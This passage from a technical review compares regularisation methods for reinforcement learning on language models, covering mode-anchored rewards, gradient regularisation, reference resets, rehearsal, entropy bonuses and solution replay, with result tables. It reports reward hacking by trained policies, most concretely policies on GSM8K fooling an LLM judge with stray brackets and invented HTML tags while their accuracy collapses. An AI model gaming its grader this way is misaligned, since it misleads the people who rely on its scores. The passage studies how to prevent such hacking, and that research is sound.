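Miao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with this method and compared it with PPO using a KL penalty. GPT-4 preferred the new policy's answers on all four test sets:

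| Test set | Energy-loss penalty better | Tie | KL penalty better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful dialogue | 59% | 30% | 11% |
| Harmless dialogue | 46% | 33% | 21% |
| AlpacaFarm instructions | 51% | 29% | 20% |
| Summarisation | 57% | 25% | 18% |

This is more direct evidence about replacing the KL penalty than the PAR experiments provide, because the objective has no KL term. But the method still has a fixed anchor, since it penalises any departure from the starting model's energy loss. This anchor is much looser than KL because it compares only one number per prompt, and very different policies could have the same number.

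The win rates measure quality rather than diversity. Miao and colleagues interpret their method as a form of entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, which normally encourages variety. But the penalty does not depend directly on how widely the policy spreads its probability, so a policy that always gave the same answer would incur no penalty if its energy loss matched the starting model's.

### Making good responses equally likely

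A sigmoid depends only on a response's score, so it treats a common good answer and a rare one alike. GX-Chen and colleagues propose a reward that also depends on the reference model's probabilities. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), has four steps:

1. Sample a batch of responses from the policy and score them.
2. Choose a threshold τ above which a response counts as good.
3. Among the good responses, find the one with the highest probability under the reference model and call it z.
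4. Change the rewards of the good responses, leave the others as they are, and train as usual with the KL penalty.

The new reward for a good response y is

R̄(y) = R(z) + β · [ log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) ]

The second term is a bonus for being unlikely under the reference model. In the optimal policy, it exactly cancels the advantage that more common responses would otherwise have:

π_ref(y) · exp( R̄(y)/β ) = π_ref(z) · exp( R(z)/β )

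The right-hand side is the same for every good response, so the optimal policy gives them all the same probability. GX-Chen and colleagues choose the most common good response as z so that the good responses are also more likely than the rest.

This table applies the method to the four responses from the earlier example, with β = 0.1 and a threshold of 0.9.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
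| Original reward | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Optimal policy, original reward | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.10 | about 0 |
| New reward | 1 | 1.029 | 1.069 | 0 |
| Optimal policy, new reward | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | about 0 |

The chance that two samples differ rises from 57% to 67%, while the average original reward falls only from 0.99 to 0.97. Lowering β to 0.02 would leave the three good responses equally likely, whereas C would almost disappear under the original reward. The cancellation is not exact with forward KL, but in this example A, B and C would still have probabilities of about 32%, 31% and 36%.

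The method needs the KL term. At β = 0 the bonus disappears and all good responses earn the same reward, so training can drift to one of them by chance. But, as GX-Chen and colleagues describe, the method also selectively reduces KL regularisation for high-reward responses. If the reward comes from a reward model, some of those responses may be reward hacks, and the hacks that the reference model rarely produces get the largest bonuses. This risk is much lower for tasks with checkable answers.

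GX-Chen and colleagues first tried the method on outputting 1 or 2 at random, a task where ordinary training had nearly always collapsed. With the new reward, many runs produced both numbers about equally often. These runs matched ordinary training on correctness, so the diversity did not come from more wrong answers. The method gave similar benefits with forward and reverse KL.

They also trained Qwen3-1.7B to answer creative questions, using one reward model for training and another for testing. A response counted as good if it scored above a high percentile of its batch. They added the new reward to RLOO, which judges each response against the average of the others for the same prompt and was also one of the comparison methods.

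| Training | Score from the separate reward model | N-gram diversity | Embedding diversity | Functionally distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

The gains over RLOO with reverse KL are modest relative to the standard errors, which are about 0.1 for the score from the separate reward model and 0.24 for the number of distinct answers. Forward KL gave a clearer advantage, but the comparison does not separate the effect of the new reward from that of the changed penalty. Scoring with a separate reward model gives some reassurance against reward hacking, although the two models may share errors.

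Whether training preserved the starting model's diversity depends on the measure. Every trained model had more varied wording than the starting model but less variety in meaning, as measured by the embeddings. The new reward did not reverse the loss of variety in meaning.

One possible reason is that the method equalises the probabilities of individual texts, not of ideas. If one idea has 1,000 good phrasings and another has ten, giving every phrasing the same probability makes the first idea 100 times as likely as the second. The method has no information about which texts express the same idea.

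An experiment on drug discovery produced a similar pattern. GX-Chen and colleagues added the method to REINVENT, an algorithm that trains a language model to write chemical structures, and ran each version five times with a fixed number of reward evaluations. On one task, the average number of different high-reward molecules rose from 6,569 to 6,834, but there is no sign that they covered a wider range of chemistry. The number of broadly different structural groups fell from 67 to 59, though results varied enough between runs that this may not be a real decline.

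## Gradient regularisation and periodic resets of the reference

Gradient regularisation steers training away from policies whose reward would change sharply if their weights changed slightly. Unlike reward shaping, it does not change the scores that the policy trains on. Ackermann and colleagues used it without a KL penalty, and in most of their tests it produced better answers than a KL penalty. They also found that a KL penalty usually works better if the current policy periodically becomes the new reference model. They did not measure output diversity or abilities outside the training task, but another group found that a closely related method helps a model keep solving problems that it would otherwise stop solving.

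### Why sharp peaks are suspicious

Ideally, training would raise the proxy reward while keeping the reward model accurate on the policy's own responses. The usual measure of that accuracy is the Bradley–Terry loss, which is low when the reward model assigns high probability to the choices annotators make. But computing it during training would require annotators to keep comparing the policy's latest responses. Ackermann and colleagues therefore looked for a sign of declining accuracy that they could compute without new comparisons.

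Suppose a judge gives a wrong answer 1 point out of 5, but gives the same answer 5 points when it contains some odd brackets. The two responses are nearly identical, so their true quality can hardly differ by 4 points, and at least one score must be wrong. The argument for gradient regularisation builds on this in three steps:

1. Penalising large gradients steers training towards flat maxima, where small changes to the weights barely affect the average reward.
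2. At a flat maximum, small changes to a response also have little effect on its reward, so the policy rarely gives two similar responses with very different scores.
3. Such pairs reveal errors in the proxy reward, so making them rarer removes one source of error.

For the third step, they prove a lower bound on how much the proxy's Bradley–Terry loss exceeds that of the true reward:

excess loss ≥ 2 · [ σ(K) − σ(L·δ) ]² · P

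P is the chance that two sampled responses are within a distance δ of each other but differ by more than K in proxy reward. L is the fastest rate at which true reward can change with distance, and K must be larger than L·δ. If K is 3, L·δ is 0.5 and P is 10%, the excess loss is at least 0.022.

The proof assumes that responses are points in a continuous space, that the policy draws them from a Gaussian distribution with a fixed spread, that the proxy reward is smooth, and that the true reward changes only gradually between nearby responses. Text does not meet these conditions exactly, and the distance between responses would have to reflect their meaning. In mathematics, changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong, so the true reward may itself have sharp peaks. Under the bound, sharp pairs show that the proxy is wrong, but a proxy without them may still be wrong.

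### The objective and the update

With gradient regularisation, training maximises

J(φ) − γ · ‖∇J(φ)‖²

where φ stands for the policy's weights, J is the average proxy reward, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The objective contains no reference model.

Differentiating the penalty exactly would require second derivatives, which are expensive to compute for a language model. Ackermann and colleagues approximate them by comparing two ordinary gradients of the loss, which is the reward with its sign reversed:

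g₁ = ∇Loss(φ)

g₂ = ∇Loss(φ + ε · g₁)

combined gradient = g₁ + γ · (g₂ − g₁) / ε

Because g₁ points towards higher loss, the second gradient is computed at a point where the reward is slightly lower. Suppose the reward's slope in one direction is 2.00 at the current point, with ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.03. If the slope at the second point is 1.99, the reward is getting steeper, and the combined gradient shrinks to 1.7. If the slope there is 2.01, the reward is levelling off, and the combined gradient grows to 2.3. The policy therefore moves more slowly where the reward steepens and faster where it levels off.

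The second gradient reuses the responses from the first, so it adds little time. In the runs on MATH, a set of competition problems, generating responses took 7.4 seconds per step, and gradient regularisation lengthened the policy update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds.

### Instruction following

Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano labelled the preference data for the reward models and later compared the policies' answers with reference answers. This table gives the policies' win rates.

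| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularisation | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularisation did best at every model size, but its lead was large only at 3 billion parameters, where the comparison covered just two values of β. In three repeats of the whole process at 1.5 billion parameters, including the fine-tuning and reward model training, it beat the KL penalty by 3.2, 1.6 and 1.7 percentage points. The KL penalty's win rate varied much more across these repeats, from 25.1% to 38.5%. Resets did best in the repeat with the most accurate reward model.

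They also stopped each run early, based on its win rate during training. The table therefore compares policies near their best and doesn't show how long training with each method could continue without harm.

Gradient regularisation did less well in an appendix experiment on summarisation. Pythia 1B, a small open model, reached 58.4% at the best of four regularisation strengths, compared with 62.2% with a tuned KL penalty in the main summarisation experiment. Both figures appear to be win rates under the same gold reward model, but the training lengths may have differed, and the appendix used one run per setting. The comparison is still a reason to doubt that gradient regularisation always beats a well-chosen KL penalty.

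### Mathematics with a program or a model as judge

The largest differences were on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In some runs a program checked the final answer, and in others Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct saw the correct answer and graded each response from 1 to 5. The table shows true accuracy on test problems.

| Source of the reward and policy size | Before training | No regularisation | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
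|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Program, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Model, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Model, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The fall from 37.5% to 1.9% is a severe capability loss on the task the model was being trained for. Unregularised policies had learned to fool the judge with unnecessary brackets and made-up HTML tags. In the smaller model, the gradient norm began to rise as the hacking started. The KL penalty and gradient regularisation both prevented the collapse, but gradient regularisation left the policy more accurate than the KL penalty did.

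The KL penalty might have done better with more tuning. For mathematics, Ackermann and colleagues reused β = 0.05 from the instruction-following experiments, and it did worse than no penalty when a program checked the smaller model's answers. They did not tune γ for mathematics either, but they tried two learning rates for gradient regularisation. They also put the KL term in the loss, possibly using the K3 formula that is common with GRPO. Shah and colleagues found K3 in the loss less effective than K1 in the reward.

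Even with a program as judge, the models could take a shortcut, because formatting earned up to 3 points and correctness only 2. Without regularisation, the smaller model optimised mainly for formatting. Gradient regularisation made it follow the format slightly less well but solve more problems.

Training with gradient regularisation raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH from 46.3% to 57.6%, compared with 54.8% without regularisation. The next table groups the test questions by how often the starting model answered questions of that kind correctly.

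| Starting model's accuracy on the category | Gradient regularisation, step 250 | Step 1,000 | No regularisation, step 250 | Step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 15.4 | 16.2 | 15.2 | 14.3 |
| 20–40% | 39.8 | 41.8 | 39.0 | 37.6 |
| 40–60% | 57.9 | 58.7 | 57.7 | 56.2 |
| 60–80% | 75.7 | 76.5 | 76.2 | 73.9 |
| Above 80% | 87.9 | 89.2 | 87.0 | 87.9 |

After step 250, the unregularised policy improved only on the easiest questions. Ackermann and colleagues interpret this as a mild form of reward hacking, in which training focuses on easy questions at the expense of hard ones. But the reward also gave up to 1 point for numbered lists and words such as "First" and "Next", so formatting could again have contributed. In every group, the final policy was still more accurate than the starting model, so the declines reversed some of the gains from training but did not erode the model's original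 capabilities. The experiment did not include a run with a KL penalty for comparison.

### Errors that are not sharp

Ackermann and colleagues warn that gradient regularisation could favour flat but wrong maxima of the proxy reward. It might then cause reward hacking, and a low gradient norm would be falsely reassuring. They did not observe this and know of no proxy reward with such maxima.

Length bias might be one such case. A reward model that gives slightly more reward for each extra sentence has a broad slope, not a sharp peak, and the slope ends only at the maximum answer length. Their instruction-following experiments did not test this well because they limited responses to 106 tokens, less than half the length answers reached in Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT runs. A general preference for lists could also survive, since one list-filled answer would score much like another.

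### Resetting the reference model

With periodic resets, the current policy replaces the reference model every R training steps. The penalty falls to zero at each reset, then grows as the policy moves away from the new reference. WARP makes a similar change gradually by using a moving average as its reference.

Ackermann and colleagues tested resetting the reference model every 200 steps on TL;DR, a task of summarising Reddit posts. They used an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. The table shows how often this gold model rated the policy's summary higher than a reference summary.

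| Policy | Fixed reference | Periodic resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For Pythia 1B, they also plotted the gold reward against KL from the original model. No fixed value of β matched the frontier with resets. This is direct evidence that resets can improve quality at the same drift, although they made no difference to the win rate of the larger Qwen model.

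The formula for the optimal policy does not predict this advantage. Each stage multiplies a response's probability by exp(r/β), so after k stages

π_k(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( k · r(y) / β )

The optimum after k stages with resets is the same as for a single run with a fixed reference and a coefficient of β/k, so five stages at β = 0.3 should produce the same policy as one run at β = 0.06. In practice, the two methods reached similar proxy rewards after 1,200 steps, but the gold reward was much higher with resets. Lowering β in stages while keeping the original reference also helped, but less than resetting.

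Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to the path that training takes. After each reset, the gradient norm jumped while the reward climbed, then fell once the reward had levelled off. The policy's sensitivity to small weight changes and the reward model's Bradley–Terry loss fell with it. They conclude that long stages between resets let the policy settle in a flat region, where the reward model is more accurate. Longer stages did give a better frontier, which is consistent with this explanation. But each stage also used a much stronger penalty than the fixed-reference runs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of flatness.

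The same formula suggests that resets, like WARP's moving anchor, reduce diversity. If two good answers start out equally likely and differ by 0.1 in reward, the optimum after one stage at β = 0.3 favours the better one by 1.4 to 1. After five stages the odds are 5.3 to 1, and after 20 they are about 790 to 1.

Keeping part of the original anchor would limit this. The method in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* is equivalent to using a reference proportional to π₀^α · π_t^(1−α), where π₀ is the starting model, π_t the current policy and α the original anchor's share. If training converges, the optimal policy is the same as with a fixed anchor and a coefficient of αβ, so the total change is limited. Adding this combined penalty to PPO raised its win rate over the starting model on helpful dialogue from 81% to between 88% and 90%, as judged by a 72-billion-parameter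 model.

### Resets in very long training runs

Ackermann and colleagues took the idea of resets from ProRL, a 2025 method that NVIDIA researchers developed for long training on reasoning tasks. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao et al., 2025) describes such training for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. A program checked the answers, and the eight successive runs took about 16,000 GPU-hours.

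They used a very small KL penalty, with β = 0.0001. When validation scores fell or stopped improving, they reset both the reference model and the optimiser's memory of past gradients. Scores on programming problems fell sharply when they continued the first run without a reset, and rose again after a reset with all other settings unchanged. The test does not show which of the two resets helped, and later resets often coincided with new data, longer responses or changes to the reward.

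Liu and colleagues explain that the KL term can come to dominate the loss as the policy drifts. At their β, 100 nats of drift would add only 0.01 points to the penalty, but they used the K3 formula, which can become enormous for a single token. If the policy samples a token to which it gives a probability of 0.001% and the reference model gives 50%, K3 is about 50,000, and that token alone adds 5 points to the penalty. A reset removes such spikes by making the two models identical again.

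The small penalty also slowed the fall in entropy, which dropped sharply in a comparison run with β set to zero. But entropy does not show whether a model keeps several good solutions. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) tested ProRL models by sampling a very large number of answers. One version solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved within the sampling limit, 39 of them outside mathematics. Overall, though, the trained models lost more questions than they gained. On the 2024 AIME, a 30-question mathematics competition, the starting model solved 93.3% of the questions within 8,192 attempts, and an earlier ProRL model solved 83.3%.

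That is a difference of three questions, and some of the starting model's successes may be lucky. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and a model that guesses the right number once in 1,000 attempts will almost certainly do so at least once in 8,192. The comparison also covers the entire training recipe, so we can't tell whether a run without resets would have lost more questions or fewer.

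### Whether flatness keeps answers varied

Ackermann and colleagues did not report how far the policies trained with gradient regularisation drifted from their starting point, so their results show better quality without an anchor, but not necessarily at larger drift. The effect on diversity is also uncertain. In one summarisation experiment, strong gradient regularisation lowered the reward model's loss on pairs of the policy's responses below its initial value. Pairs of identical responses would have a loss of log 2, or 0.69, the same as guessing. The policy had evidently not collapsed to one summary per post, but it could still have lost much of its variety.

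The penalty can work for or against diversity, as a simplified policy whose logits are trained directly shows. The gradient for response i is p_i · (r_i − J), where p_i is the response's probability, r_i is its reward and J is the policy's expected reward. If there are only two responses, with rewards of 1 and 0.9, the squared gradient is largest when they are equally likely and about 640 times smaller when the better one has a probability of 99%. The penalty therefore slightly favours the more concentrated policy, and it is zero when only one response remains.

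Tied rewards can reverse the effect. Suppose two correct answers each earn 1, while wrong answers earn 0 and make up 20% of responses. The squared gradient is 0.038 if the correct answers have probabilities of 40% each, and 0.051 if they have 79% and 1%. The penalty therefore favours an even split, unlike the reward or a KL penalty towards an uneven reference model. This benefit fades as the policy approaches perfect accuracy, because the gradient approaches zero for any split.

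Experiments on tasks with checkable answers show a benefit of this kind. In *Flat-RLVR*, Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026) trained without a KL penalty and used sharpness-aware minimisation, which takes the gradient at slightly worse weights and applies it to the current ones. Ackermann and colleagues set γ and ε both to 0.001 in their mathematics runs, so their combined gradient reduces to g₂. This makes the two methods nearly the same, except that Kim and colleagues fix the size of the weight shift, apply it only every few steps and add some further adjustments.

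They proved that their method widens the gap between common and rare correct answers no more than GRPO does, as long as the flattening effect outweighs the approximation error over the run. In a test on fixed responses, the rarest correct ones kept more probability than under GRPO. This table gives results for a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics and a 1.5-billion-parameter model on programming, averaged over three runs.

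| Training | Mathematics, pass@1 | Mathematics, pass@256 | Programming, pass@1 | Programming, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 16.7% | 60.8% | 42.3% | 91.5% |
| GRPO | 18.5% | 59.4% | 56.7% | 85.6% |
| GRPO with flatness | 18.2% | 61.4% | 54.5% | 89.6% |

On programming, the method recovered about two thirds of the lost pass@256 but lowered single-attempt accuracy by 2.2 points. The gain on mathematics is within the uncertainty of the runs. With a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, Kim and colleagues also counted the questions that the starting model could solve but the trained model couldn't. These made up 6.3% of all questions after training with GRPO and 2.8% after training with the flatter version. The questions were all mathematical, so the counts don't measure the loss of unrelated abilities.

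The experiments did not include a KL-penalised run, a shorter GRPO run or a higher sampling temperature. Any of these might have produced a similar trade-off between accuracy on one attempt and success over many. Pass@256 also does not show whether the model kept several solutions to each problem.

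## Adding a separate protection for diversity

Ensembles, merged reward models, reward shaping and gradient regularisation mainly change which responses earn high scores. They can stop reward hacking, but they don't penalise a policy for always giving the same excellent answer. The rescaled reward of GX-Chen and colleagues is an exception, since it makes several good answers equally attractive. Other designs leave the reward alone and add a term that protects variety directly. In most experiments, these designs kept more variety than ordinary training did. However, some of them need a program that can check answers, and their developers did not test them against a reward known to be hackable.

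### Rehearsing the starting model's answers

Li and colleagues replace the usual reverse KL penalty with a divergence that averages over the reference model's answers, so that it grows when the policy abandons one of them. Before training, they sample eight answers to each question from the starting model. If at least six are correct (seven for Qwen models), they treat the question as mastered and draw one more answer, which they store if it is correct. The remaining questions are for exploration. The training loss is

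Loss = L_reward(exploration questions) + η · D(mastered questions)

where η sets the weight of the divergence D. On exploration questions, the model learns from the reward with no KL term. On mastered questions, it receives no reward and only has to stay close to the starting model. With forward KL, D is the average of log π_ref(a) − log π(a) over the stored answers a. Only the second part depends on the policy, so this amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the starting model's own correct answers. Li and colleagues describe it as rehearsal.

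They also tried Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure. If u is the policy's probability for a stored answer divided by the reference model's, that answer contributes

½ · [ u log u − (u + 1) · log( (u + 1)/2 ) ]

When an answer becomes 100 times less likely than it was, the forward KL penalty for it is 4.6 and the Jensen–Shannon penalty is 0.32. The Jensen–Shannon penalty stays below 0.35 however rare the answer becomes. After the 100-fold drop, its gradient with respect to the answer's log-probability is also only about 2% of forward KL's, so it does little to bring back an answer that the policy has almost lost.

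In the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the Bird dataset to write SQL database queries. They tested it on Bird, on another SQL dataset called Spider, and on six sets of mathematics problems. The mathematics column gives the average pass@k, with k between 8 and 64.

| Training | Bird, single answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
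| None (starting model) | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no KL | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

The mathematics results are the clearest evidence about capability loss. Training on SQL lowered the model's mathematics score by 8 points without a KL term and by 12 points with reverse KL, but hardly lowered it with either form of rehearsal. On Bird itself, pass@16 was as high with reverse KL as with forward KL, and all four trained models scored below the starting model.

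Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics produced a different pattern. Its average pass@k rose from 65.4 to 67.7 without a KL term, 68.0 with reverse KL, 70.4 with forward KL and 70.7 with Jensen–Shannon, so there was no general decline to prevent. On the 30 questions of the 2025 AIME, however, the share solved fell from 56.7% to 40% with reverse KL and to 53.3% with Jensen–Shannon.

These comparisons change more than the direction of the divergence. The rehearsal runs also separate out mastered questions and stop rewarding them, which runs with an ordinary reverse-KL penalty do not do. Li and colleagues also tried intermediate divergences, apparently with the same separation. The one closest to reverse KL scored 57.9 on mathematics, compared with 48.5 for the ordinary penalty. Much of the benefit may therefore come from rehearsing old answers, whichever divergence measures the drift. The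 reverse-KL runs also used a weight of only 0.01, because runs with weights above 0.02 learned no better than runs without a penalty.

Rehearsal can also hold back learning. When Li and colleagues used all 8,958 training questions for both learning and rehearsal, pass@16 on Bird reached 76.6, higher than before training, but single-answer accuracy was 57.4, below that of GRPO without a KL term. They recommend rehearsing only the questions that the starting model answered correctly in all eight attempts, and storing all eight answers. Those questions made up 8% of the data, and the trained model scored 61.4 on single answers and 73.5 on pass@16.

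Li and colleagues also report that a model trained with reverse KL used one style of solution, while a model trained with forward KL used several.

### Giving entropy its own weight

Soft Preference Learning, the method of Slocum and colleagues, favours variety of any kind, including answers that the reference model rarely gives. It splits the KL penalty into its entropy bonus and its pull towards the reference model, and gives the entropy bonus a separate weight, α:

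J(π) = E[ r(y) ] + α · H(π) + β · E[ log π_ref(y) ]

Its optimal policy is

π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) · exp( r(y)/α )

This distribution is the ordinary KL-penalised optimum raised to the power β/α and rescaled. Raising α above β therefore flattens it, much as a higher sampling temperature does. But the ratio α/β acts on complete responses and keeps them in the same order of likelihood. Sampling temperature acts on one token at a time, so it can change that order.

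The next table applies the formula to the four responses from the earlier example, with β = 0.1.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| α = 0.1 (ordinary KL penalty) | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.10 | about 0 |
| α = 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.001 |
| α = 1 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.10 |

Doubling α almost doubles the share of C, a good response, and barely raises the share of D, a worthless one. But at α = 1, D is as common as it was in the reference model. At this setting, the policy also reproduces people's preferences in proportion if the reference model is neutral. Slocum and colleagues found that values of α between β and 1 worked best in practice.

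They train the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, y and y′, by maximising

log σ( α · log[ π(y)/π(y′) ] − β · log[ π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′) ] )

which is the DPO objective when α equals β.

To test whether a higher sampling temperature would work as well as Soft Preference Learning, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on dialogue preferences and sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. They paired three measures of quality with three of diversity. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than DPO at raised temperatures in all nine pairings, and it beat sampling methods that exclude unlikely tokens in six. When asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative, the DPO model often reused the same name and family relationship. Raising its temperature to 1.4 varied the stories but filled them with fragments that were not words.

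A second experiment sampled 128 solutions for each mathematics problem and counted the problem as solved if any was right. On the hardest school problems, Soft Preference Learning did 10% better than DPO and 4% better than DPO sampled at a raised temperature. It solved as many problems with 84 attempts each as DPO did with 128. On easy and medium problems, where one attempt is often enough, ordinary DPO did best. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, stayed close to DPO's, so the extra variety did not obviously reduce the model's knowledge.

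### Maximising entropy above a quality floor

Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, start from a different question: among all policies that are good enough, which is the most varied? They maximise entropy subject to a minimum average reward, which they set to the average that the ordinary KL-penalised optimum achieves. The solution is

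π(y) = exp( λ · r(y) ) / Z

where λ is the multiplier that enforces the floor. Equal rewards now mean equal probabilities, so A and B would be equally likely whatever the reference model preferred. A variant also limits the KL from the reference model, which brings that model back into the formula:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(λ₂/(λ₂+1)) · exp( λ₁ · r(y)/(λ₂+1) )

Both solutions belong to the same family as Soft Preference Learning. The first has β = 0 and α = 1/λ, and the second has β = λ₂/λ₁ and α = (λ₂ + 1)/λ₁. The objectives for training on preference pairs also match. The floor provides a principled way to choose the weights, but Pan and colleagues fixed them in advance (1/λ was 0.004), so they did not check during training whether the policy met the floor.

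Dropping the reference model is riskier than the four-response example suggests. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ different texts of 100 tokens, nearly all of them nonsense. At 1/λ = 0.004, one extra point of reward makes a text about 10¹⁰⁹ times as likely, so nonsense would still outweigh good answers unless its reward were several points lower. Pan and colleagues avoided this in practice, probably because they began with instruction-tuned models and trained for a single pass at a low learning rate. The starting model then acts as an anchor even though it does not appear in the formula.

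They tested four models on MT-Bench. GPT-4o scored the quality of the answers. The diversity score is an average of measures of wording, meaning and sentence structure over repeated samples. The table gives results for the two largest models.

| Training | Qwen2.5 7B, diversity | Quality | Llama 3.1 8B, diversity | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 37.3 | 7.78 | 39.5 | 7.67 |
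| KL penalty | 37.0 | 7.90 | 38.0 | 7.80 |
| Soft Preference Learning | 40.8 | 7.82 | 37.2 | 6.71 |
| Entropy with a floor | 38.7 | 7.92 | 39.2 | 7.84 |
| Entropy with a floor and a KL limit | 38.3 | 7.96 | 39.7 | 7.31 |

Entropy with a floor beat the KL penalty on diversity and quality for all four models, although some of the quality differences are within the noise. Soft Preference Learning produced the most varied output on the larger Qwen model and the least varied on the larger Llama model, where its quality also fell sharply. Pan and colleagues blame the method's separate treatment of entropy and the pull towards the reference model. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because their variant with a KL limit has the same objective with different weights. The choice of weights for each model probably matters more.

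With both new methods, all four models scored within about 0.1 points of their starting MMLU scores. This is reassuring, but the scores may have held steady only because the gentle training changed the policies little.

### Replaying verified solutions

An entropy bonus can spread probability over answers that nobody has checked. d'Aliberti and colleagues protect only solutions that the policy has already found and a program has confirmed. The first time a correct solution to a training problem appears, they store one example of it, up to a limit of 16 per problem. Each training update then adds a second loss, computed on one problem's stored examples, to the usual loss on fresh answers:

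L_replay = −(1/|B|) · Σ_c log π(e_c | x) / |e_c|

B is the set of solutions stored for problem x, e_c is the example of solution c, and |e_c| is its length in tokens. Each solution counts once, no matter how often the policy has found it.

If we treat each solution as a single outcome, the average of −log π over k stored solutions can be rewritten as

−log P_B + log k + KL( U ‖ q )

where P_B is their total probability, q is how the policy divides that probability among them, and U is an even division. Lowering the loss makes the stored solutions more likely overall and evens out the split. The last term is a forward KL, as in the rehearsal method of Li and colleagues, but its target is an even spread over discovered solutions and not the reference model.

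Replay also counters the feedback loop that makes common solutions more common. It changes a stored solution's logit in proportion to 1/k − π, where k is the number of stored solutions and π is the solution's probability. With four stored solutions, this value is 0.249 for a solution whose probability has fallen to 0.1%, close to the maximum of 0.25, even if the policy no longer samples that solution.

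The following results are averages over the five ModeBench tasks for Qwen2.5-0.5B.

| Training | PCMD | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | 0.004 | 0.444 |
| With replay of one solution per problem | 0.218 | 0.707 |
| With replay of all stored solutions | 0.372 | 0.796 |

Rehearsing a single success accounts for more than half of each gain, so balancing different solutions can explain only part of the benefit. In a separate test, weighting the solutions equally produced about 0.3 more distinct solutions per problem than weighting them by how often the policy had found them, but had no clear effect on pass@8. Replay increased diversity less in a 3-billion-parameter model, by 0.13 in PCMD.

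A strong KL penalty also preserved diversity in the ModeBench experiments, so the next table compares a penalty of β = 0.3 with replay on the same small model.

| | PantryPlan, PCMD | PantryPlan, pass@8 | MathIR, PCMD | MathIR, pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 0.3 | 0.931 | 0.825 | 0.099 | 0.207 |
| Replay | 0.557 | 0.797 | 0.039 | 0.816 |

On PantryPlan, where the starting model's answers were already varied, the older method is better on both measures. On MathIR, replay solves about four times as many problems within eight attempts, but nearly all its correct answers to a given problem are the same. Replay can keep only the answers the policy finds, and on MathIR the policy evidently found little variety.

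With a 7-billion-parameter model, d'Aliberti and colleagues had only one run per task. On MathIR, training without replay ended with no correct answers, while training with replay reached a pass@8 of 0.744. On PantryPlan, which the model could already do, pass@8 fell from 0.88 to 0.76 without replay and to 0.78 with it, so replay did not prevent a loss there.

Replay required less than half a megabyte of stored examples and made the whole training job only about 1% longer. It can also help when a program checks only the final answer, regardless of the method used to reach it. On the AMC23 competition problems, replay raised pass@32 from 76.7% to 85.0%, close to the starting model's 87.5%. These tests show that the model kept more of its mathematical range, but they do not cover unrelated abilities.

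### What the designs depend on

Only replay and the simplest form of entropy maximisation leave the reference model out of the objective.

| Design | Reference model | Program that checks answers | Reward in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehearsal with forward KL or Jensen–Shannon | Supplies the stored answers | Required | Checked SQL and mathematics |
| Soft Preference Learning | Part of the objective | Not required | Preference pairs |
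| Entropy with a quality floor | Optional | Used for mathematics only | Preference pairs, checked mathematics |
| Replay of verified solutions | Not used | Required, and replaying several solutions requires telling them apart | Checked answers |

Two of these designs used preference pairs, an imperfect training signal that a policy can overoptimise. But neither Slocum and colleagues nor Pan and colleagues tracked an independent measure of quality as the policy drifted, so their results do not show whether an entropy term delays reward hacking or makes it worse.

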